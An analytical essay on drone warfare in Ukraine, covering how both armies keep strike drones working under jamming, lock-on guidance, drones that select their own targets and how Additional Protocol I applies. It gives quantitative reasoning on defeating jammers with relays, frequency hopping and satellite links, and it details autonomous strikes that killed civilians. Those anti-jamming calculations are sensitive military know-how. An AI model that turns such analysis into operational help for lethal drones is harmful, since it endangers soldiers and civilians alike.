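Neither side publishes how many relays it flies or how long they last. A relay's cost per strike depends on how long it survives. A $2,000 relay that supports 20 strikes adds $100 to each, similar to the cost of a lock-on module, but one that the enemy shoots down on its second flight adds $1,000.

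### Changing frequencies and hopping

The cheapest way to keep a radio link is to move to a frequency the enemy isn't jamming. Drone makers have done this repeatedly, but the advantage lasts only until the enemy adapts its jammers.

The control link of Ukraine's mid-range Hornet drone uses the same frequencies as ordinary Russian handheld radios and some of the Russian army's tactical sets, according to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which draws on Russian examinations of the wreckage. The link's weak signals are hard to pick out among the Russian traffic, and a broadband jammer that blocks them may also cut off nearby Russian troops. The drone sends video on separate bands that typical Russian drone detectors mostly don't cover, although a portable spectrum analyzer can still find the video signals.

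In frequency hopping, the pilot's transmitter and the drone's receiver switch channels many times a second, following the same seemingly random list. A jammer without the list can either jam one channel and miss most of the commands, or spread its power thinly over all of them. Common hobby control links already use frequency hopping, so many ordinary FPV drones have some of this protection.

A frequency-hopping radio link can survive heavy losses. Suppose it sends 100 commands a second and a jammer blocks half of the channels. A Betaflight controller registers a lost signal after 100 milliseconds, or ten blocked commands in a row. The chance of that in any given tenth of a second is about 1 in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰), but it rises to 35 percent if the jammer blocks 90 percent of the channels. Hopping therefore works well against a narrowband jammer but fails quickly once the defender covers most of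 the band with enough power.

Some control links also work even when the command signal is weaker than the surrounding noise. The Hornet's LoRa link spreads each piece of information over a wider band and a longer time than the data alone would need. This works for commands because they contain very little data. Video contains far more, and cheap analog video transmitters stay on one channel.

Radio improvements and relays work well together. The figures below again assume a pilot 10 km from the target or a relay 2 km from it, and a jammer of equal power at the target that spreads its noise over 900 MHz:

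| Control link | Distance from the target when it fails | Time to impact at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio, no relay | 333 m | 13 s |
| Radio that can read a signal ten times weaker than the noise | 105 m | 4 s |
| Ordinary radio with a relay | 67 m | 3 s |
| Better radio and relay | 21 m | 1 s |

These conditions favor the pilot. If the defender finds the link's frequency and concentrates the same power on 10 MHz, every distance becomes about nine and a half times longer. Even the best combination then fails 200 m from the target, eight seconds before impact. A stronger jammer also lengthens the distances.

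### Mesh modems

In a mesh network, every drone can pass on data for the others. If one drone is shot down or flies behind a hill, the modems look for another route. The network therefore has no single point of failure, as long as enough drones are close enough together.

Shaheds originally flew to fixed coordinates without a pilot, but Russia now uses mesh networks that can connect them to an operator. In CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire*, a Ukrainian captain named Maslii says the drones form networks in the air, send video back to Russia and can take commands from an operator deep inside the country.

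In January 2026 a drone hit the middle of a moving civilian train in eastern Ukraine. Beskrestnov said it was probably a Shahed that a pilot was steering through a mesh modem or possibly a Starlink terminal (Kottasová and Tarasova-Markina, 2026, *Russia is using Starlink to make its killer drones fly farther*). If he is right, the pilot had a working link and could probably see the train, so a link gives the operator a chance to spare civilians but doesn't ensure that he will.

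The Hornet can also carry mesh modems. Trench Art's *Ukraine Has A Truck-Hunting A.I. Drone* (2026) says the drone appears to use a mesh network with Starlink as a booster. In principle, one drone with a satellite terminal could connect several others nearby. A mesh suits drones flying in a group, but a lone FPV drone has no others nearby to relay its data. The modems also transmit by radio, so the enemy can still jam or locate them.

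### Satellite links

A Starlink terminal on a drone connects to the internet through satellites about 550 km up. Its antenna points a narrow beam at the sky, so it picks up relatively little noise from a jammer on the ground. The pilot can be almost anywhere. Farrell describes the Zozulia, a heavy Ukrainian attack drone whose pilots can sit in a control room in any part of the country.

In early summer 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence first warned that Russia was using Starlink on drones, after investigators found satellite terminals in the wreckage of Shaheds, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026). By January 2026, Ukraine had evidence of hundreds of attacks by Russian drones with Starlink. A terminal cost between $250 and $500. Beskrestnov said Russia's BM-35 attack drone could fly up to 500 km with one. He also said one in three Molniyas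 hit its target when a swarm with Starlink attacked energy facilities in the Chernihiv region, and he credited the satellite link. But two in three still failed, so jamming wasn't the only thing stopping them.

Ukraine has used the Hornet since spring 2025. It costs around $5,000 according to Farrell, cruises at 100 to 120 km/h and has struck up to 160 km behind the front. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of the Azov corps says his unit added Starlink itself to drones such as the Hornet. Ukraine launched several thousand Hornets in the summer of 2026, according to Interia's *Strach w Kijowie. Ukraińskie zdolności bojowe na łasce Muska*. Hornets are a tiny share of the millions of drones Ukraine builds each year, but they can reach targets that ordinary FPV drones can't.

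As fiber prices rose, Starlink became an alternative for smaller drones too. In Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*, the Ukrainian manufacturer Oleksiy Babenko priced 35 km of fiber at $700 and a Starlink terminal at 18,000 hryvnias, or about $420. Ptashka showed its 50 km fiber-optic drone in December 2025 and, a year later, presented a satellite-controlled FPV drone with a claimed range of 70 km.

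### Losing the satellite in a dive

The analyst Dmytro Zhluktenko says Hornets lose Starlink in steep dives, which is plausible given the geometry. The antenna lies roughly flat on top of the drone and can steer its beam about 55 degrees to any side. In a 60-degree dive, a satellite directly overhead is out of reach. One behind the drone may still be in view, but the terminal has to switch to it during the last few seconds of the attack.

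Shumlianskyi, however, reports that the Hornet remains controllable in a dive. Both accounts can be right. He says the drone typically locks on at 300 to 500 m and dives from a height of 200 to 300 m. If it starts its dive 300 m up and 500 m from the target, it descends at about 37 degrees, so its antenna can still reach an overhead satellite. The link is more likely to drop if the pilot starts the dive closer to the target or has to turn sharply to follow a truck.

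Lock-on lets the software steer the drone over the last 500 m, which takes only about nine seconds at the 200 km/h that Shumlianskyi gives for a dive. But Shumlianskyi also mentions misses in which the software didn't allow for small obstacles or couldn't turn the drone sharply enough.

### When the provider cuts the link

A satellite link can also fail for political or commercial reasons. In February 2026 SpaceX introduced a list of approved terminals in Ukraine and made terminals restart if they moved faster than 90 km/h for two minutes, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). These changes cut off Russia's access and stopped its satellite-linked drones, which jammers had not done.

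Ukraine had the same trouble in October. Early on 14 October, Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began cutting off fast-moving terminals without warning. The limit was 60 km/h at first and rose to 161 km/h that evening, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit*. Normal service returned on 24 October, but Volodymyr Zelensky said on 12 November that the restrictions were back. By the end of November, Ukrainian military sources said the limit applied only over Russian-occupied territory. Elon Musk said the U.S. government controlled Starshield's speed limits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was Musk's decision, and SpaceX denied there were any restrictions.

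The limit affected some drones much more than others. The Hornet cruises well below 161 km/h, but Euromaidan Press reports that it can dash at up to 200 km/h and dive at up to 300 km/h. UNITED24 Media found that a terminal loses its connection two to three minutes after breaking the limit, while a dive lasts only about nine seconds. The October limit alone therefore shouldn't cut off a Hornet that speeds up only for its final dive, though a long dash beforehand could break the connection. Faster drones such as the FP-2, which has a range of up to 700 km, were among the hardest hit. A Ukrainian commander told the Kyiv Independent that the limit also made mid-range drones easier to intercept or evade (*Starshield speed restrictions return, hampering efforts to intercept Russian drones, Zelensky says*).

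Some units reported gaps of 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h, according to UNN's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine explained how restrictions on Starlink's operation* (2026). The 60 km/h limit on the first day may explain this. At those speeds, a drone covers 300 to 670 m during such a gap, about as far as a Hornet's whole final attack. Lock-on could complete the strike if the gap began just after the pilot had marked a truck, but he might never see the truck if the gap began just before that.

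Starlink has also failed by accident. During a global outage in July 2025, Ukrainian forces kept attacking without video feeds, according to Forces News, a British military news service. The drone commander Robert Brovdi, known as Magyar, called for more than one kind of connection.

### How the fixes compare with lock-on

| Fix | Does the link survive jamming? | Can the pilot abort until impact? | Range | Added cost | Main weakness |
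|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber-optic cable | Yes | Yes, unless the cable breaks | Often 10–20 km; makers claim up to 50 km | About $200–300 for 10 km; nearly $1,000 for 30 km | Weight, snags and the price of fiber |
| Relay drone | Better than a direct radio link, but not immune | Yes, while both halves of the link work | Depends on the attack drone's endurance and the relay's position | A second drone, spread over the strikes it survives | The enemy can shoot down the relay and cut off several drones |
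| Hopping or unusual frequencies | Until the enemy covers the band with enough power | Often not, if there is a jammer at the target | About 5–15 km for an average FPV drone | Small for hobby radios | The enemy adapts its jammers |
| Mesh modems | Better than a single link, but not immune | Yes, while a route remains | Grows with the number of drones | No reliable public price | Needs several drones within radio range |
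| Satellite terminal | Usually | Often, but a steep dive can break the link | Up to 160 km recorded for the Hornet | About $250–500 | The provider can restrict or cut it |
| Lock-on | It does nothing for the link | Only if the link still works | The last 100–1,000 m | About $50–100 for a TFL-1; more for an integrated system | The lock can slip, and the pilot must mark a target first |

An FPV crew attacking a tank with a jammer on it can use either fiber or lock-on to get the drone through the last few hundred meters, so a crew that pays for a cable has less reason to pay for lock-on as well. Both armies roughly followed this pattern in 2025, when they concentrated on fiber. Bondar described the cable as a much simpler solution to the same problem.

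If fiber and lock-on were only substitutes, the jump in fiber prices should have pushed crews from fiber to lock-on. Brave1 reported a tenfold rise in hits with AI guidance by September 2026, which is some evidence of that shift. But early that year, deliveries of fiber-optic drones were also running at almost three times the 2025 average. The army was buying more drones of every kind, so growth in both doesn't show which one crews preferred.

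A better link makes lock-on more useful because more drones keep their video until the pilot can mark a target. If half of the jammed drones flown by Jajcay's team had kept their video that long, lock-on would have raised the team's hit rate from 43 to about 53 percent. If a relay or a better radio had increased that share to 90 percent, the hit rate would have reached about 60 percent. Lock-on also lets a relay stay farther from the target if the connection only has to last until the drone is 500 m away.

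After the operator marks the target, the link adds less to the hit rate. A good pilot can still correct a slipping lock or aim for a weak point, but the software can do most of the remaining steering. A working link then mainly lets the operator abort. That is a good reason to pay for another 300 m of control if a commander is worried about civilians or his own troops, though he may see little reason to do so if he cares only about hits.

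The Hornet combines several of these fixes because each covers a different part of the flight. Visual navigation guides it to the target area when satellite navigation fails. Starlink, mesh modems or radio let the pilot search for trucks far beyond the range of his own antenna, and lock-on guides the final dive. If a provider imposes a speed limit or the enemy jams a frequency, another link can take over. Most Hornet strikes have used AI guidance, according to a source cited by Janes, a defense publisher, so Ukrainian crews still use lock-on even when a drone has an unusually good link.

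The Hornet can probably navigate to the target area alone, as the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin says, but its operator needs a link to choose a target. Shumlianskyi describes an operator who sees the detected targets on his screen and decides which one to attack. If the Hornet lost every link before he had chosen, its software would have to choose for the attack to go ahead. Kuzyakin thinks the satellite link hardly matters. In Lenta.ru's *Задачи Starlink в американской «машине-убийце» объяснили* (2026), he says Ukraine uses Starlink on the Hornet only to watch it work. He argues that Russian systems had closed the whole front-line zone to Starlink by early 2026, yet the Hornets kept flying. A simpler explanation is that the Russian systems didn't block Starlink everywhere, since Ukraine's satellite-linked strikes expanded that summer.

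## When does finishing a strike become choosing the target?

With lock-on, the pilot chooses the target, and with machine target selection, the software does, but many designs fall in between. In these, a human decides some things before the link ends, such as the route, the site or the kind of object, and software decides the rest.

### A planned route to a parked bomber

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers at several air bases. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal on the way, that they then followed a route planners had set in advance, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected the target.

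This lost-link default resembles ArduPilot's option to continue an automatic mission. The planners had chosen the target before launch. A parked bomber is about the easiest kind of target to choose in advance because it is large, it seldom moves, and satellite images show where it is.

The SBU's short description doesn't specify what "detecting" involved. Each route may have ended at one parking stand, with the software only checking that a bomber was there. Recognition would then have limited when the drone could attack, because its warhead would not have armed over an empty stand. But if a route ended among several aircraft and the drone flew at the first one it recognized, the software chose which bomber to hit.

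Either version kept the drone close to what the planners intended, because few things on an air base look like a bomber, apart from decoys.

### Bumblebee and the pilot's switch

A venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has supplied Ukrainian units with a small quadcopter called the Bumblebee. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, reports that it has flown thousands of combat sorties. *Ukranian Drones* describes one of these sorties in detail.

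A Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses near the occupied village of Borysivka. Russian jammers had stopped a Ukrainian pilot's two attempts to hit the place with ordinary attack drones. For the third attempt, a different pilot, call sign Lipa, flew a Bumblebee high over the village and pointed its camera at the eastern side of one building. His navigator compared the picture with a digital map and agreed it was the target. Lipa then flipped a switch that handed control to the software. The drone lost its signal as it descended, but kept correcting its own heading and speed and exploded against an outer wall. Another drone filmed the hit, but the crew couldn't tell whether it had hurt anyone.

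This is lock-on. Two people had examined the building before the link failed, and the software didn't change their choice.

But the Bumblebee's software also draws green squares around possible targets earlier in the flight, including soldiers, vehicles and bunkers, often before the pilot has noticed them. The drone can therefore already find targets and fly into them, but the pilot must use a switch to move from the first step to the second. Ukrainians who work with the Bumblebee told the reporter that Schmidt's engineers have not programmed it for full autonomy and that a human must designate each target. Removing that requirement would probably require only a software change.

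A pilot can also decide less than the system's design assumes. If he accepts a green square after one glance at a poor image, he has formally chosen the target but mostly trusted the software.

Longer lock-on ranges make this more likely. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes an add-on module called Underdog and had supplied more than 50,000 of them to front-line units by the end of 2025. Early versions could fly the last 400 m of an attack, and by summer 2025 the range had grown to 2,000 m. On the basic FPV camera described earlier, a 7 m tank 2,000 m away would be little more than one pixel long. Underdog shows the pilot an enlarged, stabilized view, but he still needs good optics to know what he is marking.

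### Sending a drone to find an oil tank

X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, trains its software to recognize kinds of objects, such as fuel tanks, warships and parked aircraft. Its drones navigate to a distant area, such as a seaport, and then use their cameras to find and attack these targets. The founder, who withheld his name, said that a drone can fly 500 km and still fail because it misses slightly, but "now we train on an oil tank and it hits."

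Humans choose the site and the kind of object here, but if the depot has a dozen fuel tanks, the software picks which one to hit. This is machine target selection, though the choice may hardly matter because any of the tanks would satisfy the planners. It would matter much more if the drone drifted off course and the software picked a heating-oil tank behind an apartment block.

Some crews keep a human involved until late in the flight. Andrii, who flew more than 100 missions with X-Drone's software in 2025, sent his drones to places where reconnaissance had already found something valuable, then handed control to the software for the final attack. X-Drone's founder says the company had supplied more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons by late 2025, but he didn't say how many could find a target without a pilot marking it first.

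### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone flew toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Their names and ages come from The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

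The main account is *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report of 24 August that relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They say that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to this particular gas station, and that once it got close, its software was to pick the exact point to hit, most likely the propane tanks, because its developers had trained it to recognize them.

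The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Ukraine says Russia had been testing drones of this kind over the city since May. Local air defense officials told Kramer that the drones in those tests had aimed at gas pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centers.

Nobody has established why Russia chose those targets. Propane tanks have some advantages for a test, since they stay still, look much alike everywhere and burn visibly when hit. A target in a city may also have suited the testers, because a drone that transmits nothing can't report its result, but residents and news agencies would photograph the damage.

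An ordinary Molniya instead uses simple lock-on, which follows a moving patch of high contrast without classifying it as a tank or a truck, according to Kateryna Bondar's 2026 CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. She writes that every mass-produced version has this feature by default. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engine Molniya-2 in September 2025, so it could put better software on a drone that its crews already use in large numbers.

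### What the wreckage shows

The Ukrainian findings are consistent with a drone that picked its own target, but most of them also fit a simpler explanation, that the drone flew to preset coordinates by visual navigation and hit whatever was there.

| Ukrainian finding | Would a preset flight to coordinates also explain it? | Published check from outside Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas | Yes | Reporters saw the debris of two other drones |
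| No radio signals from the group | Yes | None |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running neural networks | Yes, if it handled visual navigation | Nvidia identified it from photographs of the two other drones |
| Images of the terrain stored on the computer | Yes | None |
| Code listing the kinds of target the drone should recognize and attack | No, unless the drone carried the code without using it | None |

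The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio. They would also fit a fiber-optic drone, but the published accounts don't mention a reel of fiber, so there was probably no human at the controls. That doesn't show what picked the target, since the basic Shahed has no pilot either.

In Kramer's report, Bondar called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module shows that the drone could run recognition software, but the drone could also use the same computer only to navigate by matching roads and rivers. The code is stronger evidence because a typical recognition program includes a plain list of the categories it can detect, so investigators could learn what its developers trained it to look for without interpreting the neural network. If the code also contains instructions to steer toward a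 detected tank, the case for machine target selection is close to conclusive. Outside specialists could check this quickly if Ukraine published the relevant files.

Ukrainian officials say the module from the Zaporizhzhia attack wasn't encrypted, so they could read its code. About six drones flew in that group, so the module may not have come from the one that killed the three civilians. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the Times report. The photographs show modules from two drones that had failed to explode.

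The crash doesn't show whether the drone chose its target. The drone hit the building before it reached the gas station, so nobody saw it turn toward a propane tank. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would have hit the same wall if its route had been too low. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects." Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defenses, went further, saying that "machines are making decisions to strike."

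All the technical findings come from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in stricter controls on the chips that reach Russia. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports a Russian response. However, Ukraine had recovered similar wreckage before 6 July, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna, and Russia had already put the same type of computer in other weapons. Ukraine is therefore probably right that Russia was testing drones that pick their own aim point. It is less certain that the drone that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii was running such software when it crashed.

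Even if it was, the software didn't kill them by choosing the wrong target. The men who programmed the flight had already picked a civilian gas station in a city, and the drone failed to get past a building. A pilot with working video might have climbed over the building or turned away from the people below. Or he might have carried on, as the pilot of the Shahed that hit a moving passenger train in January probably did.

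### V2U

People seem to decide less in advance when they use the V2U, a Russian attack drone. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*, the drone can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h and look for objects that match stored pictures of tanks, artillery, rocket launchers and air defenses. Its crew would choose an area and the types of equipment to look for, but not a particular site.

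Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded the V2U as a fully autonomous weapon, partly because the drone's hardware changed. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had LTE modems, which could have linked them to an operator over a mobile phone network. Those it recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. The drone's Jetson Orin computer and YOLOv5, the recognition program it reportedly runs, are both suitable for finding targets.

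As with the Molniya, the missing modem shows that nobody could steer the later drones by radio, but not that they picked their own targets. The recognition software matters more. Bondar writes that it recognizes vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification," which is puzzling because YOLOv5 normally does classify what it finds. A V2U that reacts only to movement and contrast might attack either a tank or a tractor, whereas one that can tell them apart could ignore the tractor.

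Bondar's other evidence is the way the drones fly. Six or seven V2Us travel together at different heights, each with distinctive markings painted on its wings. If air defenses shoot one down, the rest scatter and then regroup. She suggests that each drone uses its camera to recognize the others by their markings, which would let them coordinate without radio. She calls this reading "inferential" and says it can't be confirmed with certainty.

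Some of this may have simpler explanations. Several drones launched on the same route would look like a formation, and planners might assign them different heights to prevent collisions. The markings could help the launch crew tell the drones apart. Scattering and regrouping after a loss would be harder to explain this way, so good footage of it would be valuable.

In the most notable report, from May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled over it and then attacked together. If the software did this alone, it overrode part of what humans had decided before launch. But the V2Us that Ukraine recovered in the next two months still had modems, so these seven probably had them too. An operator could have seen the gathering on screen and ordered the attack, and a witness on the ground could not have told the difference. The modems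 also cast doubt on Euromaidan Press's description of the V2U that summer as totally autonomous.

Other accounts are more cautious. *Ukranian Drones*, written around the end of 2025, says no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a combat mission. Bondar's report of April 2026 says Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties," but in August she told Kramer that the July strike would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with self-targeting AI had killed civilians. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were wounded rather than killed, or if there was too little documentation to show that the software had chosen the target.

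Searching an area also gives the software more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly identifies one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a target. With lock-on this hardly matters, because the pilot has already picked the vehicle. But when a drone searches for its own target, one misidentification is enough for it to attack a civilian vehicle, and a drone that flies past 200 of them has an 18 percent chance of making at least one such mistake (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

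### Ukraine's own tests

Humans reportedly decided the least in a Ukrainian case. In June 2026 the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy made public what he said was a test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes ten drones that cut their own communications link, searched for targets and attacked without human input. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), an earlier summary of the New Scientist report on the test, says the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered and describes the test as a one-off.

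On this account, humans chose a stretch of the front but no category of target, so the choice of area is the only protection for anyone the drones shouldn't hit. That may be reasonable over trenches that only Russian soldiers occupy, but only if the crew's information is correct and stays correct until the drones arrive.

The evidence is thin. Kokhanovskyy works in the drone industry, and Ukraine's government hasn't confirmed the test. Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and engage targets without a human. Tom's Hardware's summary of the Times report presents the 2024 killings as fact but doesn't make clear who confirmed them.

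A better-placed source, Mykhailo Fedorov, described the more recent tests in Crimea in an interview at the end of July 2026, just after Volodymyr Zelensky had dismissed him as defense minister. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Ukraine had used a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes on the Russian-occupied peninsula. The drone had not gone into mass production. Tom's Hardware adds that the targets were fuel storage and military equipment, and Meduza notes that no deaths from these strikes had been reported.

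Fedorov ran the ministry for six months and would have known about such a program. He also mentioned the weapon among the technologies he might work on if he moved to a private company, which gives him a reason to present it favorably. He didn't explain how much the crews decided before launch. Sending the drone to a known fuel depot to find a tank would mean they decided about as much as Russia is thought to have done in Zaporizhzhia, and much more than if they sent it across Crimea to look for air defenses.

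Both sides are apparently testing the same kind of weapon. Humans chose the targets in both cases, and the published accounts differ most clearly in what those targets were. Ukraine reports aiming at fuel stores and military equipment, while Russia's targets in its Zaporizhzhia tests included gas stations that civilians were using.

### Launched with no link to lose

Lock-on lets a drone finish a strike if its link fails late in the flight, after a pilot has marked the target. But a V2U without a modem or a Molniya without antennas has no pilot from takeoff.

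The last human decision is therefore much older when the drone hits:

| Case | Last human decision before impact | Time to impact | How far a person could walk in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-on from 450 m, at 25 m/s | Marking the object | 18 s | 25 m |
| Lock-on from 2,000 m, at 25 m/s | Marking the object | 80 s | 112 m |
| V2U without a modem, 40 km at 60 km/h | Programming the search and launching | 40 min | 3.4 km |

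The last row assumes a direct flight, and a drone that circles while it searches would take longer. In 40 minutes, a tank column can leave a village and evacuation buses can drive in. The software would have to distinguish the buses from the tanks, because nobody can send the drone new orders.

Launching a drone without a link leaves the enemy no control signal to jam and no transmission to detect. The crew can leave as soon as the drone is in the air, which matters because pilots have become priority targets. This method is also cheap. A basic Molniya originally cost about $300, and the simplest Jetson Orin sells for $249, so a self-targeting version might cost less than $600, excluding its better camera and software development.

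The drawback of a silent drone is that its crew learns almost nothing from a flight. An FPV pilot usually sees what he is about to hit, and his video can show why he missed. If a silent drone flies into a wall, its crew may find out only from a second drone or from the news.

Because the drone has no link to jam, defenders have to stop the drone itself or fool its recognition software. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia has put up roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting. Around propane tanks, crews have propped plastic sheets at odd angles so the tanks no longer look like the pictures in the drone's training data. The sheets wouldn't affect a drone flying to fixed coordinates, so if they work, that would be further evidence that the software looks for tanks.

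The lost-link default also disappears, because there is no loss of signal to trigger it. Developers must instead decide what the drone does if it finds no match. It could dive on the last programmed point, circle until its battery runs out, disarm itself and land, or accept a weaker match than it would have a minute earlier. Neither army has published its choice. Ukrainian officials say some of the AI-guided Molniyas came down without exploding. Those may have been duds, but they could also include drones that found no target and kept their warheads safe.

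## Is a locked-on drone different from a fire-and-forget missile?

The Javelin, an American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile that the U.S. Army has used since the 1990s, steers itself to a target much as a simple lock-on drone does. A soldier finds a tank in the thermal sight, brackets it on the screen, waits for the missile to lock on, then fires and can take cover. The missile's seeker stores an image of the tank, finds the best match in each new frame and corrects the missile's course.

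Ordinary lock-on can be seen as nothing new, because a human picks the target and the weapon flies itself there, as missiles have done for decades. The War Zone made a similar point about the early Ukrainian videos, calling control of the last moments of flight "a relatively basic kind of automation". But drones and missiles could still differ in how well they see, how long they fly, how many of them armies use, where they strike and who fires them.

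### Where the comparison holds

A Javelin usually gets a clearer image of its target than a drone does. Its seeker has only 64 by 64 pixels, but they cover a narrow field of view and detect heat, so a warm engine stands out at night or under trees. If the view is about 1 degree wide, a 7 m tank 2,000 m away is about 13 pixels long. On the basic FPV camera described earlier, it would be little more than one pixel long. A drone pilot can make up for this by flying closer before marking the target, and some drones carry thermal cameras, so the weakness is mainly in cheap daylight cameras locked on from far away.

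A locked-on drone can take about as long to reach its target as a fire-and-forget missile. A Javelin takes about 14 seconds to reach a tank 2,000 m away, while a drone that locks on from 450 m takes 18. Some older weapons take far longer. A Harpoon anti-ship missile needs about seven minutes to cover 100 km, and it searches for the ship with its own radar near the end. But far fewer civilians are likely to cross its path at sea in that time than to cross a drone's path on a village street. A drone that locks on from 2,000 m flies for 80 seconds, so it is harder to defend by comparing it to a Javelin.

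The two weapons differ much more in quantity. The United States has committed more than 10,000 Javelins to Ukraine, at roughly $200,000 per missile. A single order in 2026 was for 50,000 Shrike drones. If one strike in 1,000 went wrong with either weapon, the missiles would produce about 10 errors and that one drone order would produce 50. The price also changes which targets are worth attacking. A $500 drone is cheap enough to use on motorcycles and pickup trucks, which civilians also drive, while few commanders would fire a Javelin at either.

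A Javelin gunner has to see his target, so he must be within about 4 km of it even with the newest sight. An FPV pilot may be 10 km away, and a Hornet operator can mark a truck 160 km behind the front. The remote operator may have the better view, since his camera can look down on the truck from a few hundred meters away. But a Javelin's targets are mostly at the front line, where few civilians remain, while the roads that Hornets patrol can also carry civilian trucks.

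Ease of use isn't new either, because a Javelin gunner also leaves the steering to the weapon. Soldiers can learn a drone's automatic functions in a day or less, but that is probably too little time to learn to tell an army truck from a farmer's on a poor video feed. A pilot who learns to fly by hand spends many hours watching such video. There are no public figures on whether beginners with lock-on mark the wrong target more often.

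The missile comparison is good for one strike on a tank in an open field, but much weaker when an army launches huge numbers of cheap drones at ordinary-looking vehicles.

### The option to abort

A locked-on drone gives its pilot at least as much control as a fire-and-forget missile gives its gunner, and often more. A gunner can't call back a Javelin after launch, but a drone pilot can abort for as long as his link holds. If he locks on 18 seconds before impact and the only jammer has a range of 50 m, he keeps control for the first 16 seconds. Even if the link fails the moment he locks on, he is no worse off than the gunner.

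But a crew without lock-on would rarely fire a Javelin instead, because a Javelin costs about 400 times as much as a $500 drone. It would usually fly an ordinary FPV drone, which falls when it loses its link. For most strikes in this war, it is therefore better to compare lock-on with an ordinary drone. Lock-on removes an accidental protection for bystanders, because someone who walks up to the target after the link fails is safer if the drone falls 200 m short than if it carries on.

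The option to abort may also encourage riskier strikes. A Javelin gunner knows that he can't call off the missile after firing, so he has a reason to wait for a clear road. A drone pilot might lock on near a busy crossroads, expecting to turn away if a bus appears. If a jammer then cuts the link, he can't, and he has taken a risk that the gunner would have refused. I know of no data on how often this happens. Crews can avoid the problem by treating lock-on as irreversible, even if they might still be able to abort.

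The drone also has a default for what to do if it loses its link to the pilot, which a Javelin doesn't need. Whoever set that default chose to have the drone continue the attack, but could have made it pull up, or break off if more than five seconds remained before impact. Once the link is lost, the pilot can't abort, so the default determines whether the attack continues.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

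The main rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine. Three of them matter most here:

- **Distinction.** Under Article 48, armies may direct their operations only against military objectives, never against civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality.** Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
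- **Precautions.** Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum.

Once an attack is under way, Article 57(2)(b) requires an army to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

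Article 57(2)(b) doesn't specify who must cancel or suspend an attack. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that this duty covers only people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. That seems right, since the law can't sensibly require the impossible. Artillery is lawful even though its crew can't stop a shell in the air. A pilot whose link has failed therefore doesn't breach the article merely because the drone continues its attack.

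An army still has a duty of care, though, when it uses weapons that it expects to lose control of. Otherwise it could escape the duty by choosing such weapons. Because the link will probably fail, the army has to do most of the work of meeting that duty before lock-on, when the pilot can still choose.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. The paper doesn't apply this argument to lock-on, but the reasoning fits any weapon that its user can't recall. It also notes that when the enemy is using countermeasures such as smoke or GPS spoofing, users of ordinary guided bombs need to understand the guidance to judge whether an attack is lawful.

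### Marking a target when the link will probably fail

A pilot who expects to lose his link should ask whether the strike would still be lawful if he could do nothing after marking the target. That means checking for anything that could reach the target before the drone does.

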